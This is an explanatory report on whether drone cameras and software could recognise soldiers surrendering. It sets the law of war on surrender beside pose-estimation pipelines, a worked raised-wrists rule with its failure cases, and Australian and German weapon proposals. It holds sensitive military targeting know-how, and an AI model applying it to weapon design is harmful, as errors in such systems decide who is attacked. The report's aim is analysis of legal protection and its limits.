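# Can computer vision recognise surrender in combat?

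## Surrender in the law of war

The law of war forbids attacking a soldier who has clearly shown that he intends to surrender, if the attacker recognises this or ought to. The soldier keeps that protection as long as he does nothing hostile and does not try to get away. Suppose he climbs out of a trench with his hands raised and no rifle in them while an armed drone films him. The same rule binds whoever is responsible for the drone, whether that is a remote operator who watches the video and decides when to fire or a commander who sent out a drone whose software picks its own targets.

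Surrender is the act by which a fighter stops fighting and submits to capture. Lawyers describe a person who has left the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or unconsciousness as *hors de combat*, French for "out of combat". International humanitarian law, also known as the law of war, protects such people and limits how armed forces may fight. It also determines what cameras and software would have to recognise as surrender, and its definition is less definite than the picture of a man with his hands up suggests.

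For much of history, victors could treat the defeated as they liked. Buchan, in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (2018), describes Roman commanders who owed their captives nothing and medieval knights who owed mercy to one another but not to common soldiers. The jurist Francis Lieber made the first attempt at a written code in 1863, when he drew up rules for the Union army in the American Civil War. By about 1900, most legal writers accepted that an army could not kill those who gave themselves up. Buchan traces the rule to the ideas that killing an enemy who has stopped fighting serves no military purpose, because he is no longer a threat, and that it is an affront to human dignity. Sparrow, in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), an ethical study of autonomous weapons and surrender, adds that surrender also spares soldiers on the winning side who would have died had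 the fight gone on.

### Article 41 and Rule 47

The main rule is Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, prohibits attacks on an enemy who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as hors de combat. A person qualifies if he is in the enemy's power, if he "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or if wounds, sickness or unconsciousness have left him unable to defend himself. In each case he must also abstain from any hostile act and not try to escape. The wording mentions no particular weapon, so the prohibition applies equally to a rifleman and a drone operator.

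The Protocol binds the states that have joined it, and Article 41 applies to wars between states. There is also customary law, the rules that states have come to accept as binding through their own practice. The ICRC set out to write these rules down in a 2005 study. Rule 47, which Buchan quotes in full, contains much the same grounds and the same two conditions as Article 41, and it covers civil wars as well as international ones. The study carefully describes the law but is not itself a source of law.

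Rule 47 protects persons "recognized as hors de combat" but omits the phrase about those who *should be* recognised. Read literally, it would protect only people whose surrender the attacker had actually noticed. Buchan reads customary law more broadly. From state practice, which he admits is thin, he draws a three-stage test. First, the person must have performed a positive act which clearly shows that he no longer intends to fight. Second, it must be reasonable in the circumstances to expect the other side to discern this. Third, he must have submitted unconditionally to his captor's authority.

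The second stage corresponds to "should be recognized" in Article 41. An attacker has no excuse if he saw the surrender, or if a reasonable combatant in his place would have seen it. The hard cases are those where even a reasonable combatant might have missed it. During the 1991 Gulf War, American tanks fitted with plough blades broke through Iraqi defences and filled in the trenches, burying soldiers who, on Buchan's account, had sought to surrender. In its report on the war, the US Department of Defense called the issue "one of reasonableness" and argued that an offer of surrender must come when the other side can receive it and act on it, and that a soldier who fights to the last possible moment takes a risk.

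Buchan accepts that standard and applies it to different combat situations. A combatant who meets the enemy at speed and at night may not be at fault for missing a surrender. A commander who has his enemy pinned down ought to check for surrender with any equipment readily available, such as night-vision goggles or good binoculars, provided the delay does not compromise the military objective. A drone operator is already looking through equipment of this kind. An operator with a steady view of a trapped man would find it harder to claim that nobody could have seen his hands, though a fast pass in the dark or a failing video link would make that claim easier. It is much less settled how a standard based on the reasonable combatant applies to software.

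An attacker may recognise a surrender and still fire. The closest real parallel to the drone above the trench comes from Iraq, in military logs that WikiLeaks published in October 2010 and that Buchan discusses. The crew of an American Apache helicopter attacked a truck carrying two insurgents, then radioed headquarters that the men had got out and wanted to surrender. Headquarters passed on a military lawyer's opinion that "they cannot surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets", and the crew killed them both. Adam Roberts, a scholar whom Buchan quotes with approval, called that advice "dogmatic and wrong" because troops on the ground can surrender to an aircraft if they do so clearly and unequivocally. Whether they can surrender to a machine that does not take prisoners is also disputed. The Apache crew had understood that the men wanted to surrender, so if Roberts is right, the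 mistake was in the legal advice, and a better camera would not have corrected it.

### What counts as a clear expression

None of the treaties lists the acts that express an intention to surrender. The Hague Regulations of 1907, an earlier code for war on land, come closest. They ban killing an enemy who has surrendered after laying down his arms or losing the means to defend himself. The ICRC's official 1987 commentary on Article 41, which Buchan quotes, is more specific. According to the commentary, a soldier in land warfare surrenders by laying down his arms and raising his hands. He may also cease fire, wave a white flag and come out of shelter with his hands up. A soldier taken by surprise can raise his arms in surrender while still carrying weapons. This last case is difficult for any recognition system, because a man with a rifle slung across his chest may be surrendering.

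Many national military manuals accept the combination of laying down weapons and raising hands as surrender, and Buchan concludes that it has enough support among states to count as surrender in law. Manuals differ on the white flag. Those of France, Belgium, Cameroon and the Dominican Republic treat it as a sign of surrender. The United States holds that it signals only a desire to negotiate, and Canada and Côte d'Ivoire also teach their soldiers that it does not necessarily mean surrender. The British manual gives the flag a single legal meaning, a request to communicate, but notes that in practice it has come to indicate surrender when individual soldiers or a small party show it during an action.

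American instructors illustrate the danger with an incident at Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982. Some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, a British lieutenant went forward with two men to accept what they took for a surrender, and enemy fire killed all three. The facts remain in dispute, but apparently one group of Argentines was trying to surrender and another was not. A white flag may therefore signal the surrender of only some of the soldiers in a camera's view.

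States also leave open how much clarity they expect. The US Army's *Law of Armed Conflict Deskbook*, a training text for military lawyers, puts the burden on the surrendering side to make its intentions "clear, unambiguous, and unequivocal", but it also says that "No clear rule exists as to what constitutes surrender". An engineer who turned to the law for a list of gestures to train a system on would therefore find one combination with broad support and much disagreement about the rest. Signals also vary from place to place.

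### Hostile acts and attempts to escape

A valid surrender can lapse if the person tries to escape or commits a "hostile act", which the Protocol leaves undefined. According to Buchan, the ICRC commentary's examples include resuming the fight when the chance arises, trying to communicate with one's own side, and destroying equipment. Buchan finds that states read the term more broadly, and treat disobeying the captor's instructions, such as an order to lie down or keep still, as a hostile act, though he adds that the instructions must be reasonable. In the Falklands, the head of the British Army's legal services advised that troops still under fire from other Argentines could stay in position and order the surrendering men to come forward. Men who refused would lose their protection, unless coming forward would have put them in the crossfire.

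A person therefore has to keep up a surrender over time, and Buchan describes the first signal as creating a presumption that later conduct can rebut. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (2023), a study from DCAF, the Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance, divides surrender into attempted, processing and completed phases. Most of what is relevant to a weapon's camera happens in the attempted phase. Michael Cottier, in a legal commentary reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, notes that soldiers who lay down their arms do not become prisoners of war until they actually come into the enemy's power, and that the ban on attacking people hors de combat exists to cover this interval. When infantry accept a surrender at close range, the interval may last only seconds. Under a drone with no friendly troops nearby, it could last far longer, and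 the soldier has to remain recognisable as surrendering throughout, which a single image of raised hands cannot show.

### Quarter and perfidy

Article 40 of the Protocol prohibits denial of quarter, which means ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening the enemy with this, or conducting hostilities on that basis. One soldier's failure to notice a surrender would not normally breach the article, because it involves no such order, threat or way of fighting. The third prohibition is the most obviously relevant to weapons, because it covers how a force fights.

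Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy's trust in a legal protection while intending to betray it. Examples in the ICRC's text include feigning surrender, feigning wounds and posing as a civilian. Camouflage and decoys remain lawful because they deceive the enemy without exploiting trust in the law. Soldiers who merely stop firing when a stronger weapon approaches, hoping it will pass them by, are neither surrendering nor pretending to, so they do not commit perfidy either, as Sparrow points out.

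### Retreat, empty hands, wounds and the flag of truce

Several things that look like surrender on a screen, including retreat, have a different legal meaning. A soldier running from a drone is still a lawful target. After American forces attacked Iraqi troops withdrawing near the Kuwaiti border in 1991, the Department of Defense defended the attacks by arguing that a retreating force remains dangerous. It cited the march out of the Chosin Reservoir in Korea in 1950, when outnumbered American and British troops defeated two Chinese armies while pulling back. The ICRC agrees that the law does not prohibit attacks on retreating forces, and Buchan finds no treaty or manual that supports the opposite view.

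An attacker may generally target a soldier who has no weapon. The law presumes that combatants are always taking part in hostilities, and the attacker does not have to offer them a chance to surrender first, however hopeless their position. But a person who has parachuted from an aircraft in distress must have an opportunity to surrender on reaching enemy territory, unless he is plainly engaging in a hostile act. Human rights law may also require an offer where a state controls the situation well enough to make an arrest, although courts have not agreed on when that law applies in civil wars. Buchan notes that a person may be so completely in the enemy's power, even without physical capture, that he no longer poses a threat and is therefore hors de combat. It is arguable whether a lone unarmed man beneath a drone fits that description. Unarmed civilians do not need to surrender, since the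 law already protects them from direct attack unless they take a direct part in the fighting.

Fighters incapacitated by wounds are protected without having to give any signal. An unconscious man is hors de combat, but a man with a leg wound who keeps shooting is not. A white flag used only to request talks belongs to a separate procedure. Negotiators who cross the lines under it are protected for as long as they hold that role, but the flag does not mean that their troops have surrendered.

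### Two kinds of weapon and two kinds of error

A remotely operated weapon is an uncrewed weapon whose human operator watches through its sensors and decides when it fires. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. The second definition follows a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which Sparrow uses to infer that a weapon that needs a person's permission before it can attack is not autonomous while it works that way. The same airframe could therefore be either kind of weapon, depending on whether a human operator makes the decision to attack. Recognition software may have a role in advising the operator of a remotely operated weapon, or as part of the firing decision in an autonomous one.

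In this report, "surrendering" is the positive class, the thing to detect. A missed surrender is a false negative, in which the system or the operator mistakes a surrendering person for one who is still fighting. A false surrender reading is a false positive, in which a person who has given no surrender signal appears to be surrendering, perhaps because he has raised his arms to climb a wall. Sparrow uses "false negative" in the same sense. The terms would be reversed for a system built to detect targets, where sparing an enemy soldier would be the false negative, so error rates from different sources should be compared with care. Feigned surrender is neither kind of error, because the person does give the signal and a system that detects it has made no mistake.

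Attacking a person can also be unlawful when a system correctly reports that he is not surrendering. The unconscious man in the trench, for example, is not surrendering, but the law forbids attacking him.

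## How a vision system recognises raised hands

Suppose the drone above the trench records two seconds of video in which the soldier climbs out and stands with his hands raised. Software usually processes such a clip with four programs in sequence. The first finds the people in each frame, the second follows each person from frame to frame, the third locates their joints, and the fourth classifies the position and movement of those joints. Each program uses the previous one's output, so an early mistake limits how accurate the later programs can be.

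Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) proposed a chain of this kind for weapons in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*. The group, based at the German armed forces' staff college and their university in Hamburg, wanted drones to recognise wounded and surrendering soldiers on daylight and infrared video. They suggested pose estimation, software that locates a person's joints in an image to work out the position of the limbs. The drone would then either ask its operator whether to abort or hold back its weapon automatically. They set out what such a system would need but reported no test of one. The closest working examples are rescue drones, drones that people steer by gesture, and surveillance cameras.

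### From the sensor to a tracked person

The sensor turns light, or heat in a thermal camera, into a grid of numbers. In *FlyPose*, Farooq, Brenner and Stütz (2026) flew a pose-estimation system on a quadrotor whose camera delivered Full HD frames of 1920 by 1080 pixels. At 25 frames per second, the two-second clip of the soldier would contain 50 frames. Software can later enlarge or sharpen a frame, but it cannot recover a hand that was out of shot, behind a sandbag or too small to register.

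The person detector then draws a rectangle, known as a bounding box, around each person it finds and gives it a confidence score. It passes on the box's position and size, and in many systems the next program receives only the part of the image inside the box. If the detector misses the soldier, the later programs do not analyse him, so the system cannot register his surrender. An autonomous weapon that chose its targets with the same detector might then ignore him, but one that found targets with another sensor, or attacked everything in an area, could still attack him.

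A badly placed box can cut off a surrendering man's hands, which are at its very edge, so that the pose estimator receives a picture without them. Farooq and colleagues report that their detector frequently left out an extended arm when the camera pointed down at a person, or included a background object that resembled an arm. A higher confidence threshold would remove some false detections, but they found that it also removed distant people.

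Next, a tracker compares the boxes in successive frames and assigns the same identity number to those that seem to belong to the same person. *From Skeletons to Semantics* (Sethupathy, Dumka and Schagen, 2026) describes a prototype surveillance system that used a tracker called ByteTrack. ByteTrack matches low-confidence boxes as well as high-confidence ones, so a person who passes behind someone else is less likely to lose his number. The tracker outputs a separate history for each person.

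The characteristic error in tracking is an identity switch. If a soldier with his hands raised crosses paths with a comrade who is still firing, the tracker may join the first part of each man's history to the second part of the other's. The classifier then receives one history of a man who raised his hands and resumed firing, and another of a man who stopped firing and raised his hands. Both are false, and the coordinates may not reveal the error. The tracker may also lose a soldier's identification number and assign him a new one. The new number starts with an empty history, so a system that measures how long his hands stay up has to start timing again.

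### How pose estimators find joints

A pose estimator returns keypoints, which are estimated joint positions, usually with a confidence score for each. Many current systems use the 17 keypoints of COCO, a public collection of photographs in which annotators have marked people's joints. These keypoints are the nose, eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles, and they do not include fingers, rifles or white flags. A system that uses only these points can measure raised arms, but it cannot tell whether the soldier has laid down his weapon. Raising the arms and laying down weapons is the only combination with broad support in military manuals. More detailed hand models exist, and Salih, Chaabeni and Aït Oufroukh (2026), in *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control*, used one with 21 points per hand to steer a small drone, but their operator stood less than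 a metre from the camera.

There are two main ways to compute a keypoint. The first uses heatmaps. The network divides the image of the person into a coarse grid and produces one map per joint, in which each cell's value indicates how likely the joint is to be there. It is trained to produce a small bell-shaped bump centred on the position a human annotator marked. In use, the software takes the highest peak in the left-wrist map as the position of the left wrist, and the peak's height can serve as a confidence score. *RSPose* (2025) describes a set-up in which an image 256 pixels high gives a map of 64 by 48 cells, so each cell covers about four pixels in each direction. Rounding to the nearest cell introduces a small error, which many systems reduce with a further correction step.

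In direct regression, the network outputs joint coordinates without first producing a heatmap, often as distances from a reference point on the body. Researchers long considered this less accurate, because a heatmap can represent uncertainty about where a joint is. In *ER-Pose* (2026), Li, Cheng and colleagues dispute that explanation. They argue that earlier regression systems performed worse because designers had built them around bounding boxes and treated the joints as a secondary output. They drop the box and train their network directly on the quality of the pose. *DETRPose* (2025), another recent real-time design, also finds every person and joint in a single network, and takes about 5 milliseconds (ms) per image in its published comparison.

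Estimators also differ in how they handle groups. A top-down system detects each person first and runs the pose network once per person, so ten men in a trench take roughly ten times as long as one. A bottom-up system finds all the wrists, elbows and shoulders in the image, then groups them by person. Single-stage systems, which include *ER-Pose* and *DETRPose*, do everything in one pass. Many of them still need a clean-up step that discards overlapping detections, and Li and colleagues point out that in a crowd this step can discard the better of two poses or confuse one person with another. The same errors could occur when men surrender shoulder to shoulder.

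Whatever the method, the estimator reduces the soldier to 17 pairs of coordinates and 17 confidence scores per frame. A classifier that receives only these numbers cannot check them against the picture. Sethupathy and colleagues found that their estimator sometimes turned a person's shadow into an extra skeleton. Farooq and colleagues saw left and right joints swapped more often on thermal images than on colour ones, because it was harder to tell which way a person was facing. Such a swap does no harm if both hands are up, but it could matter a great deal if one arm is up and the software is following the other.

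### How researchers score a pose

The standard measure of accuracy is object keypoint similarity (OKS), which compares an estimated pose with the one that an annotator marked:

$$\mathrm{OKS}=\frac{\sum_i \exp\left(-\dfrac{d_i^2}{2s^2k_i^2}\right)\delta(v_i>0)}{\sum_i \delta(v_i>0)}$$

Here $i$ runs over the joints, and $d_i$ is the distance in pixels between the estimated joint and the marked one. The scale $s$ is the square root of the person's area in the image, so a five-pixel error lowers the score more for a small figure than for a large one. The constant $k_i$ sets the tolerance for each type of joint. The visibility flag $v_i$ is zero if the annotator did not mark the joint, so $\delta(v_i>0)$ is 1 for marked joints and 0 for the rest. The result is an average over the marked joints, from 0 for a useless pose estimate to 1 for a perfect one.

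COCO sets $k_i$ to twice a constant $\sigma_i$, and *Calculate OKS(Object Keypoints Similarity) from two sets of keypoints*, a small open-source program, lists $\sigma$ as 0.062 for the wrist and 0.107 for the hip. For a man who covers 2,500 pixels, $s=50$, so a wrist 5 pixels out scores 0.72 and one 10 pixels out scores 0.27. A hip 10 pixels out still scores 0.65, because annotators disagree more about where a hip is.

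To score a whole system, researchers choose an OKS threshold, count every pose above it as correct, and compute a precision figure that also accounts for missed people. They repeat this for ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and report the mean, called average precision (AP). AP is a poor guide to how well a system recognises surrender. If 15 joints are perfect and both wrists are so far off that they score zero, the OKS is 15/17, or about 0.88, and the pose counts as correct at eight of the ten thresholds. Joints without a label do not affect the score at all (Ronchi, 2017), so an estimator could put an unlabelled wrist anywhere in the image without lowering it. Using AP as evidence about raised hands would require separate figures for the wrists.

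### A one-second rule, worked through

The last program in the chain converts the positions of a person's joints over time into a score. The simplest version is a rule written by a programmer. *Robotic Nonprehensile Object Transportation with a Hanging Tray* (2026), a paper about a waiter-like robot, describes one such rule. It averages the heights of whichever of the nose, eyes and ears are visible, and labels a person "hand-up" if either wrist is above that average. A stricter version for surrender would require both wrists to be above it for one second, or 25 consecutive frames at 25 frames per second.

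In image coordinates, $x$ runs to the right and $y$ runs *down* from the top edge, so a smaller $y$ is higher in the picture. Suppose the soldier's nose is at $y=104$, both eyes are at 100 and both ears are at 103. The average is 102, so both wrists must have a $y$ of less than 102 to pass. Suppose also that the software follows *FlyPose* in discarding any keypoint with a confidence under 0.4. The coordinates in the table are invented, and the man is trying to surrender in every row.

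| Position | Head line ($y$) | Left wrist ($x, y$) | Right wrist ($x, y$) | Output after one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hands raised | 102 | (222, 70) | (178, 72) | Surrender |
| Hands behind the head | 102 | (207, 106) | (193, 107) | No surrender (wrong) |
| Left hand raised, right arm injured | 102 | (222, 70) | (176, 150) | No surrender (wrong) |
| Face down, arms stretched past the head, head towards the top of the frame | 102 | (185, 80) | (215, 82) | Surrender |
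| The same man from the opposite side | 198 | (215, 220) | (185, 218) | No surrender (wrong) |
| Both hands raised, right wrist missing | 102 | (222, 70) | None | No surrender (wrong) |

The wrists of the man with his hands behind his head are four or five pixels too low to pass. On a figure of this size, a wrist placed five pixels off still scores 0.72 on the OKS scale, so an estimator could score respectably and still change the answer from one frame to the next. A tilted camera has a similar effect. *Intuitive Human-Robot Interface* (2024), which describes a drone that follows body gestures, notes that a drone's movement can tilt its camera relative to the ground. If the camera rolls by 10 degrees, a wrist 30 pixels to the side of the head shifts by about five pixels relative to the head line. A programmer could lower the line to the shoulders to include hands behind the head, but then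 a man looking through binoculars would pass as well.

The injured man would count as surrendering under the original either-wrist rule, and so would anyone who waved to a comrade, pointed at the sky or drew back an arm to throw a grenade. The two-wrist rule also produces false positives, because a soldier who grips the top of the trench to pull himself out has both wrists above his head and may well keep them there for a second.

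The rule gives opposite answers for the man lying face down when he is filmed from opposite sides, even though he has not moved, because it equates "towards the top of the picture" with "up". That is roughly right for a standing man filmed from the side but wrong for a man filmed from above. From the first side, the rule would also count a prone rifleman with his arms stretched forward as having his hands raised. A depth camera could help by measuring where the wrists are in space. *A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (2026) combines depth with keypoints in this way to read pointing gestures.

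When the estimator can't find a wrist, the result depends on how the programmer chose to handle gaps. In the table, a missing joint counts as not raised, which is a severe choice when the rule requires 25 frames in a row. If the estimator finds each raised wrist in 95 per cent of frames and the failures are independent, the chance of finding both wrists in all 25 frames is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8 per cent. Real failures come in clusters, so the true figure would differ, but a rule with no tolerance for gaps would still miss many clear surrenders.

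A programmer could instead require 20 frames out of 25, or make the signal harder to lose than to gain. Salih and colleagues took the second approach in the part of their system that checks the operator's face. It accepts the operator at a similarity score of 0.55 and withdraws acceptance only after three consecutive frames below 0.45. The same method would make a surrender reading more stable, but it would also delay the response to a man who dropped his hands and picked up a rifle.

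The rule outputs yes or no, while a trained classifier gives a probability for each kind of action. The system treats a person as surrendering if the probability of surrender exceeds a set value, called the decision threshold. Sethupathy and colleagues add up the probabilities for punching, kicking and pushing and raise an alarm if the total exceeds 0.3. An operator or firing program that receives only the final number cannot determine whether a low score is due to lowered arms, a badly cropped box or an identity switch.

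### Rules, trained classifiers and vision-language models

A designer can write a rule by hand without any recordings of surrender, but would need plenty to test it. The pose estimator that the rule relies on must still be trained on many images with labelled joints, preferably taken from above. In the study by Salih and colleagues, a geometric rule took 0.07 ms per frame and a trained classifier 0.84 ms, on a PC that received the drone's video. The pose estimation that has to come first takes much longer. *FlyPose* needed about 13 ms to detect a person and 6.5 ms to find the joints on a Jetson Orin AGX, a computer that the *FlyPose* team carried on a quadrotor with a maximum take-off weight of 35 kilograms.

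A small drone would have less computing power. *FastPose-ViT* (2025) gives some idea of processing speed on the smaller Jetson Orin Nano, although it estimates the orientation of spacecraft, not the posture of people. Its full process took about 75 ms per image, or 13 images per second, and reached up to 33 per second when different stages worked on successive images at the same time. At 13 images per second, the one-second rule would cover about half as many frames.

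A major advantage of a rule is that an investigator can reconstruct its errors. The investigator could see in a log, for example, that the right wrist was at $y=107$ and the line at 102, so the man failed by five pixels. Salih and colleagues kept such logs for each frame. They could tell that the software had found a hand in every frame of one ground test, so every error in that test came from the classification step.

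In flight, the same study's trained classifier was right on 85 per cent of frames and its rule on 65 per cent. Most of the gap came from two gestures, forward and back, which the rule inferred from changes in the apparent size of the hand and almost never recognised. The rule did better than the classifier on left and right. All the gestures came from one operator at close range, so these percentages are weak evidence of how either method would perform on soldiers. But a rule for recognising surrender could plausibly show the same pattern, working very well on the posture its author had in mind and failing completely on another.

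A classifier trained on sequences of keypoints learns patterns from examples, so it might learn that a man with one limp arm is surrendering, but only if the examples include men like him. They would also have to include people climbing, waving, throwing, aiming and carrying loads overhead, or the classifier would not learn to distinguish these movements from surrender. Hinck and colleagues suggest collecting drone footage from the internet and from armed forces' own archives, split evenly between day and night and between combatants and protected people. Someone would then have to label the footage, which does not always show what a man with his hands up intended.

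The test recordings must also show people who are not in the training set. Liu and Szirányi trained a small network on drone video of ten body gestures and reported 99 per cent accuracy in *Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation based on Deep Learning* (2021). In *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026), Varga objects that the same six people appear in both the training and the test frames, so the figure does not measure how well the network would recognise a stranger's gestures.

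Speed depends largely on how much movement the classifier needs before it can produce a result. Sethupathy and colleagues built a keypoint chain that took 2.54 seconds to produce its first result on a Jetson AGX Thor, a more powerful computer than the one in *FlyPose*. Collecting 100 frames took 2.39 seconds, and computation took only 0.15. A designer could shorten the collection period, but the classifier would then have less movement to work with.

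Errors in a trained classifier are harder to trace. An investigator can replay the skeleton to find the frame where it went wrong, or move one wrist to see if the score changes, but cannot trace the error to a particular line of code. Converting data between programs can also hide gaps in it. In the system that Sethupathy and colleagues built, the pose estimator produces 17 two-dimensional keypoints, but the classifier takes 25 three-dimensional joints, including hands and thumbs. Another network estimates the depth, and the software fills in each missing joint by copying the nearest available one with a small offset, so the classifier receives hand positions that no camera measured.

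Sethupathy and colleagues also describe a more basic limit, which they call "context blindness". A skeleton contains no objects, so handing over a wallet may look the same as shaking hands. A classifier trained on the video itself could use the rifle and the white flag, but it could also pick up irrelevant cues such as the background or a uniform, so it would need more varied footage. Liu and Szirányi chose skeletons partly because video networks were slow and difficult to train.

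The third design uses a vision-language model, a general model that takes images and text and answers in text. An engineer could ask it to describe the man in the clip, state whether he is holding a weapon and judge whether he is surrendering. This design needs no surrender recordings for training, but like the other designs it needs them for testing. The model can in principle take account of a rifle on the ground, a flag, or comrades who are still firing. It is also the slowest option and uses the most memory. On the same Jetson AGX Thor, Sethupathy and colleagues measured 5.49 seconds from the start of a clip to the answer, in which time a drone closing at 20 metres per second would cover about 110 metres. The model used 101.7 gigabytes of memory, compared with 14.5 for the keypoint chain. These figures are indicative, as they come from nine videos totalling under eight minutes. Smaller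 models would run faster, but Sethupathy and colleagues found that the heavily compressed ones that might fit on a small board gave much worse output.

Such models are also weak at the geometry on which a raised-hands rule depends. In *HandVQA* (2026), a test on hand joints, models without special training mostly scored around chance or worse. Further training raised accuracy above 80 per cent on distances and relative positions, but accuracy on joint angles generally stayed below 70 per cent. *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding* (2025), a study of stroke patients' arm movements, found that models detected motion fairly well but confused left with right. Whole arms raised against the sky are easier to judge than finger joints, so these results do not show that a model would miss a clear surrender. They do give reason to doubt that it would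 recognise one when the arms are bent, injured or half hidden, where the rule also fails.

A vision-language model answers in writing, so a reader can spot some mistakes, such as a reported rifle where there is only a stick. But the text is another output of the model and may not accurately describe how it reached its answer. Engineers also can't rely on the model to decline when it should. *Failure Modes of Vision-Language Models for Human Activity Understanding in Thermal HRI* (2026) tested seven models on questions about thermal video, including some with no correct answer among the options. Qwen3.6-27B correctly declined only 6.1 per cent of those. RoboBrain2.5 had the opposite problem, answering just 3.2 per cent of the questions that did have a correct answer. If asked to choose between "surrendering" and "fighting", a model like Qwen3.6-27B might well pick one for a man who was repairing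 a cable.

Sethupathy and colleagues favour running the fast keypoint chain continuously and using the slower model for selected events. In a weapon, the fast stage would have to pass every doubtful case to the slower model. Otherwise, the rule could filter out a man with his hands behind his head before the slower model assessed him.

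## What has been built and tested

A search in October 2026 found no published error rate for any system meant to recognise surrender, no public dataset of surrender signals and no report of a field trial. It did find one product whose developers say it detects surrender, two proposals for systems that would do so, and a photograph of a sentry gun. Armed forces and manufacturers may have unreleased results. The available figures come from similar tasks, mainly gesture recognition by drones, and the most impressive figure is unreliable.

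Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1 sentry gun to guard South Korea's border with the North. A photograph from a 2007 test shows a soldier playing an enemy who surrenders to the gun. It does not show whether software read the man's posture, a remote operator watched him on a screen, or he was simply posing, so the photograph alone is not evidence that the gun could recognise surrender. The search found no specification or test report from Samsung Techwin, so it is unclear what the company claimed about surrender.

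### A weapon that overrides its orders

In a more detailed proposal from Australia, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) argue for what they call "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI. A person would still choose the target, but the weapon would carry software that looked for a short list of things it must not hit, including protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites, signs of surrender and people who are hors de combat. If the software unexpectedly found one of these in the target area, it would override the order and switch to a failsafe.

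Galliott and Scholz contrast MinAI with "MaxAI", a system that would have to work out everything the law permits, including whether the expected harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. They consider MaxAI a distant goal. MinAI needs only a narrow set of prohibitions, which engineers could write into the weapon in advance.

MinAI's appeal is that it can stop an attack but never start one. If it misses a surrender, the weapon carries out an order it would have carried out anyway. In *AI in Weapons*, a conference version of the argument, Scholz and Galliott go further and state that such a system will never act to harm protected people. That would be true only if recognition never failed. The argument also assumes that people will give the same orders with MinAI as without it. A commander who trusted the software to catch surrenders might check less carefully, or approve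 a strike he would otherwise have refused. Galliott and Scholz raise a similar worry about more advanced AI, whose operators might lose practice at making moral decisions, but do not apply it to MinAI.

They limit the override to *unexpected* signs to make deception harder. If planners have established that an enemy painted a red cross on an ammunition store, the weapon should ignore the cross. This could work for buildings, which planners can check before an attack. It would help much less with surrender, which often begins only once the attack is under way.

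The conference paper says the recognition problems range "from easy to more difficult – but not impossible". It does not say where surrender falls in that range, and neither version reports a test of surrender recognition. Galliott and Scholz recommend that states share MinAI code and data so that outsiders can test and improve the software. Shared surrender recordings would be especially useful, but the search found none.

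### Australian trials and Athena AI

The closest thing to a public demonstration is a set of images from trials by two Australian companies, Cyborg Dynamics Engineering and Skyborne Technologies. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) reproduces images in which software has picked out a person with a white flag, another with hands behind the head, and two people with their hands in the air and an AK-47 apart from them.

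The trials appear to have used Faster R-CNN, a general detector that draws labelled boxes around objects as well as people. It learns what "hands in the air" looks like from example pictures, without first locating joints. It can also detect the rifle and the flag, which a skeleton leaves out. The person with hands behind the head is an encouraging example, because the one-second wrist rule would have missed that posture.

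Three successful images do not show how many surrendering people the software missed, or how often it applied the same labels to people who were climbing or waving. The caption calls the images highly magnified, which suggests the people were small in the original video, but it gives no distance. The person with the flag and the one with hands behind the head were not in uniform. Soldiers in helmets and packs, some with rifles still slung across their chests, could be harder to classify.

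Another illustration in the same paper shows the detector finding red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. This is much easier than recognising surrender, because a red cross has a standard shape and colour and involves no gesture, and a detector needs only one good view of it. Success with the emblem is therefore little evidence that the detector can recognise surrender.

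Devitt and colleagues suggest that software could also follow a person over time as he holds a gun, discards it and raises his hands. That would fit the law better than labelling a single frame, but they don't report that the trials achieved this. They also acknowledge that the software might wrongly cancel a lawful strike, which they say should be infrequent, though they give no figure.

Cyborg Dynamics also developed Athena AI, a decision aid that warns soldiers about people and places they must not target. Bradley (2021), in *Athena AI helps soldiers on the battlefield identify protected targets*, traces the idea to a paper by Scholz and says the system covers enemy troops who have surrendered. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, describe it as a classifier that identifies non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury.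 Unlike MinAI, which would itself override the order, Athena AI alerts the operator, who then decides.

Roberson and colleagues explain how the team worked. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios involving difficult decisions, and workshops with lawyers and ethicists led to a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. This shows that the developers took the legal problem seriously, but not how well the software recognises surrender. Roberson and colleagues also say that the team can trace every network to its training data, its results on unseen validation footage and the standard it had to meet. The company should therefore have performance figures, but the article gives none.

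The article is not an independent assessment, since its authors include Stephen Bornstein of Athena AI as well as Scholz and Devitt. It mentions an independent evaluation by a human-factors team at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, but the search found no published results from it.

Bornstein told Bradley that the software cross-checks one network against another. How much this helps depends on whether the networks make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 10 per cent of surrenders, and the system warns the operator if either one detects a surrender. If their errors are independent, the system will miss only 1 per cent. If both were trained on the same footage and fail on the same unfamiliar postures, the system could still miss 10 per cent.

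The software has since moved to an American military drone. *Teal 2 Drone Now with AI Computer Vision Capabilities* (Unmanned Systems Technology, 2023) reports that Athena AI processed thermal video from a Teal 2 night flight and successfully carried out "target recognition and battle tracking". Finding and following targets is a different task from recognising that one has surrendered.

### A German plan for drone footage

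Nobody has reported building the system described in the German proposal by Hinck and colleagues. They would add new postures to an existing pose-estimation model and train it to distinguish at least between people who are protected and people who are not. The model would have to run on a computer with little processing power and resist deliberately manipulated images.

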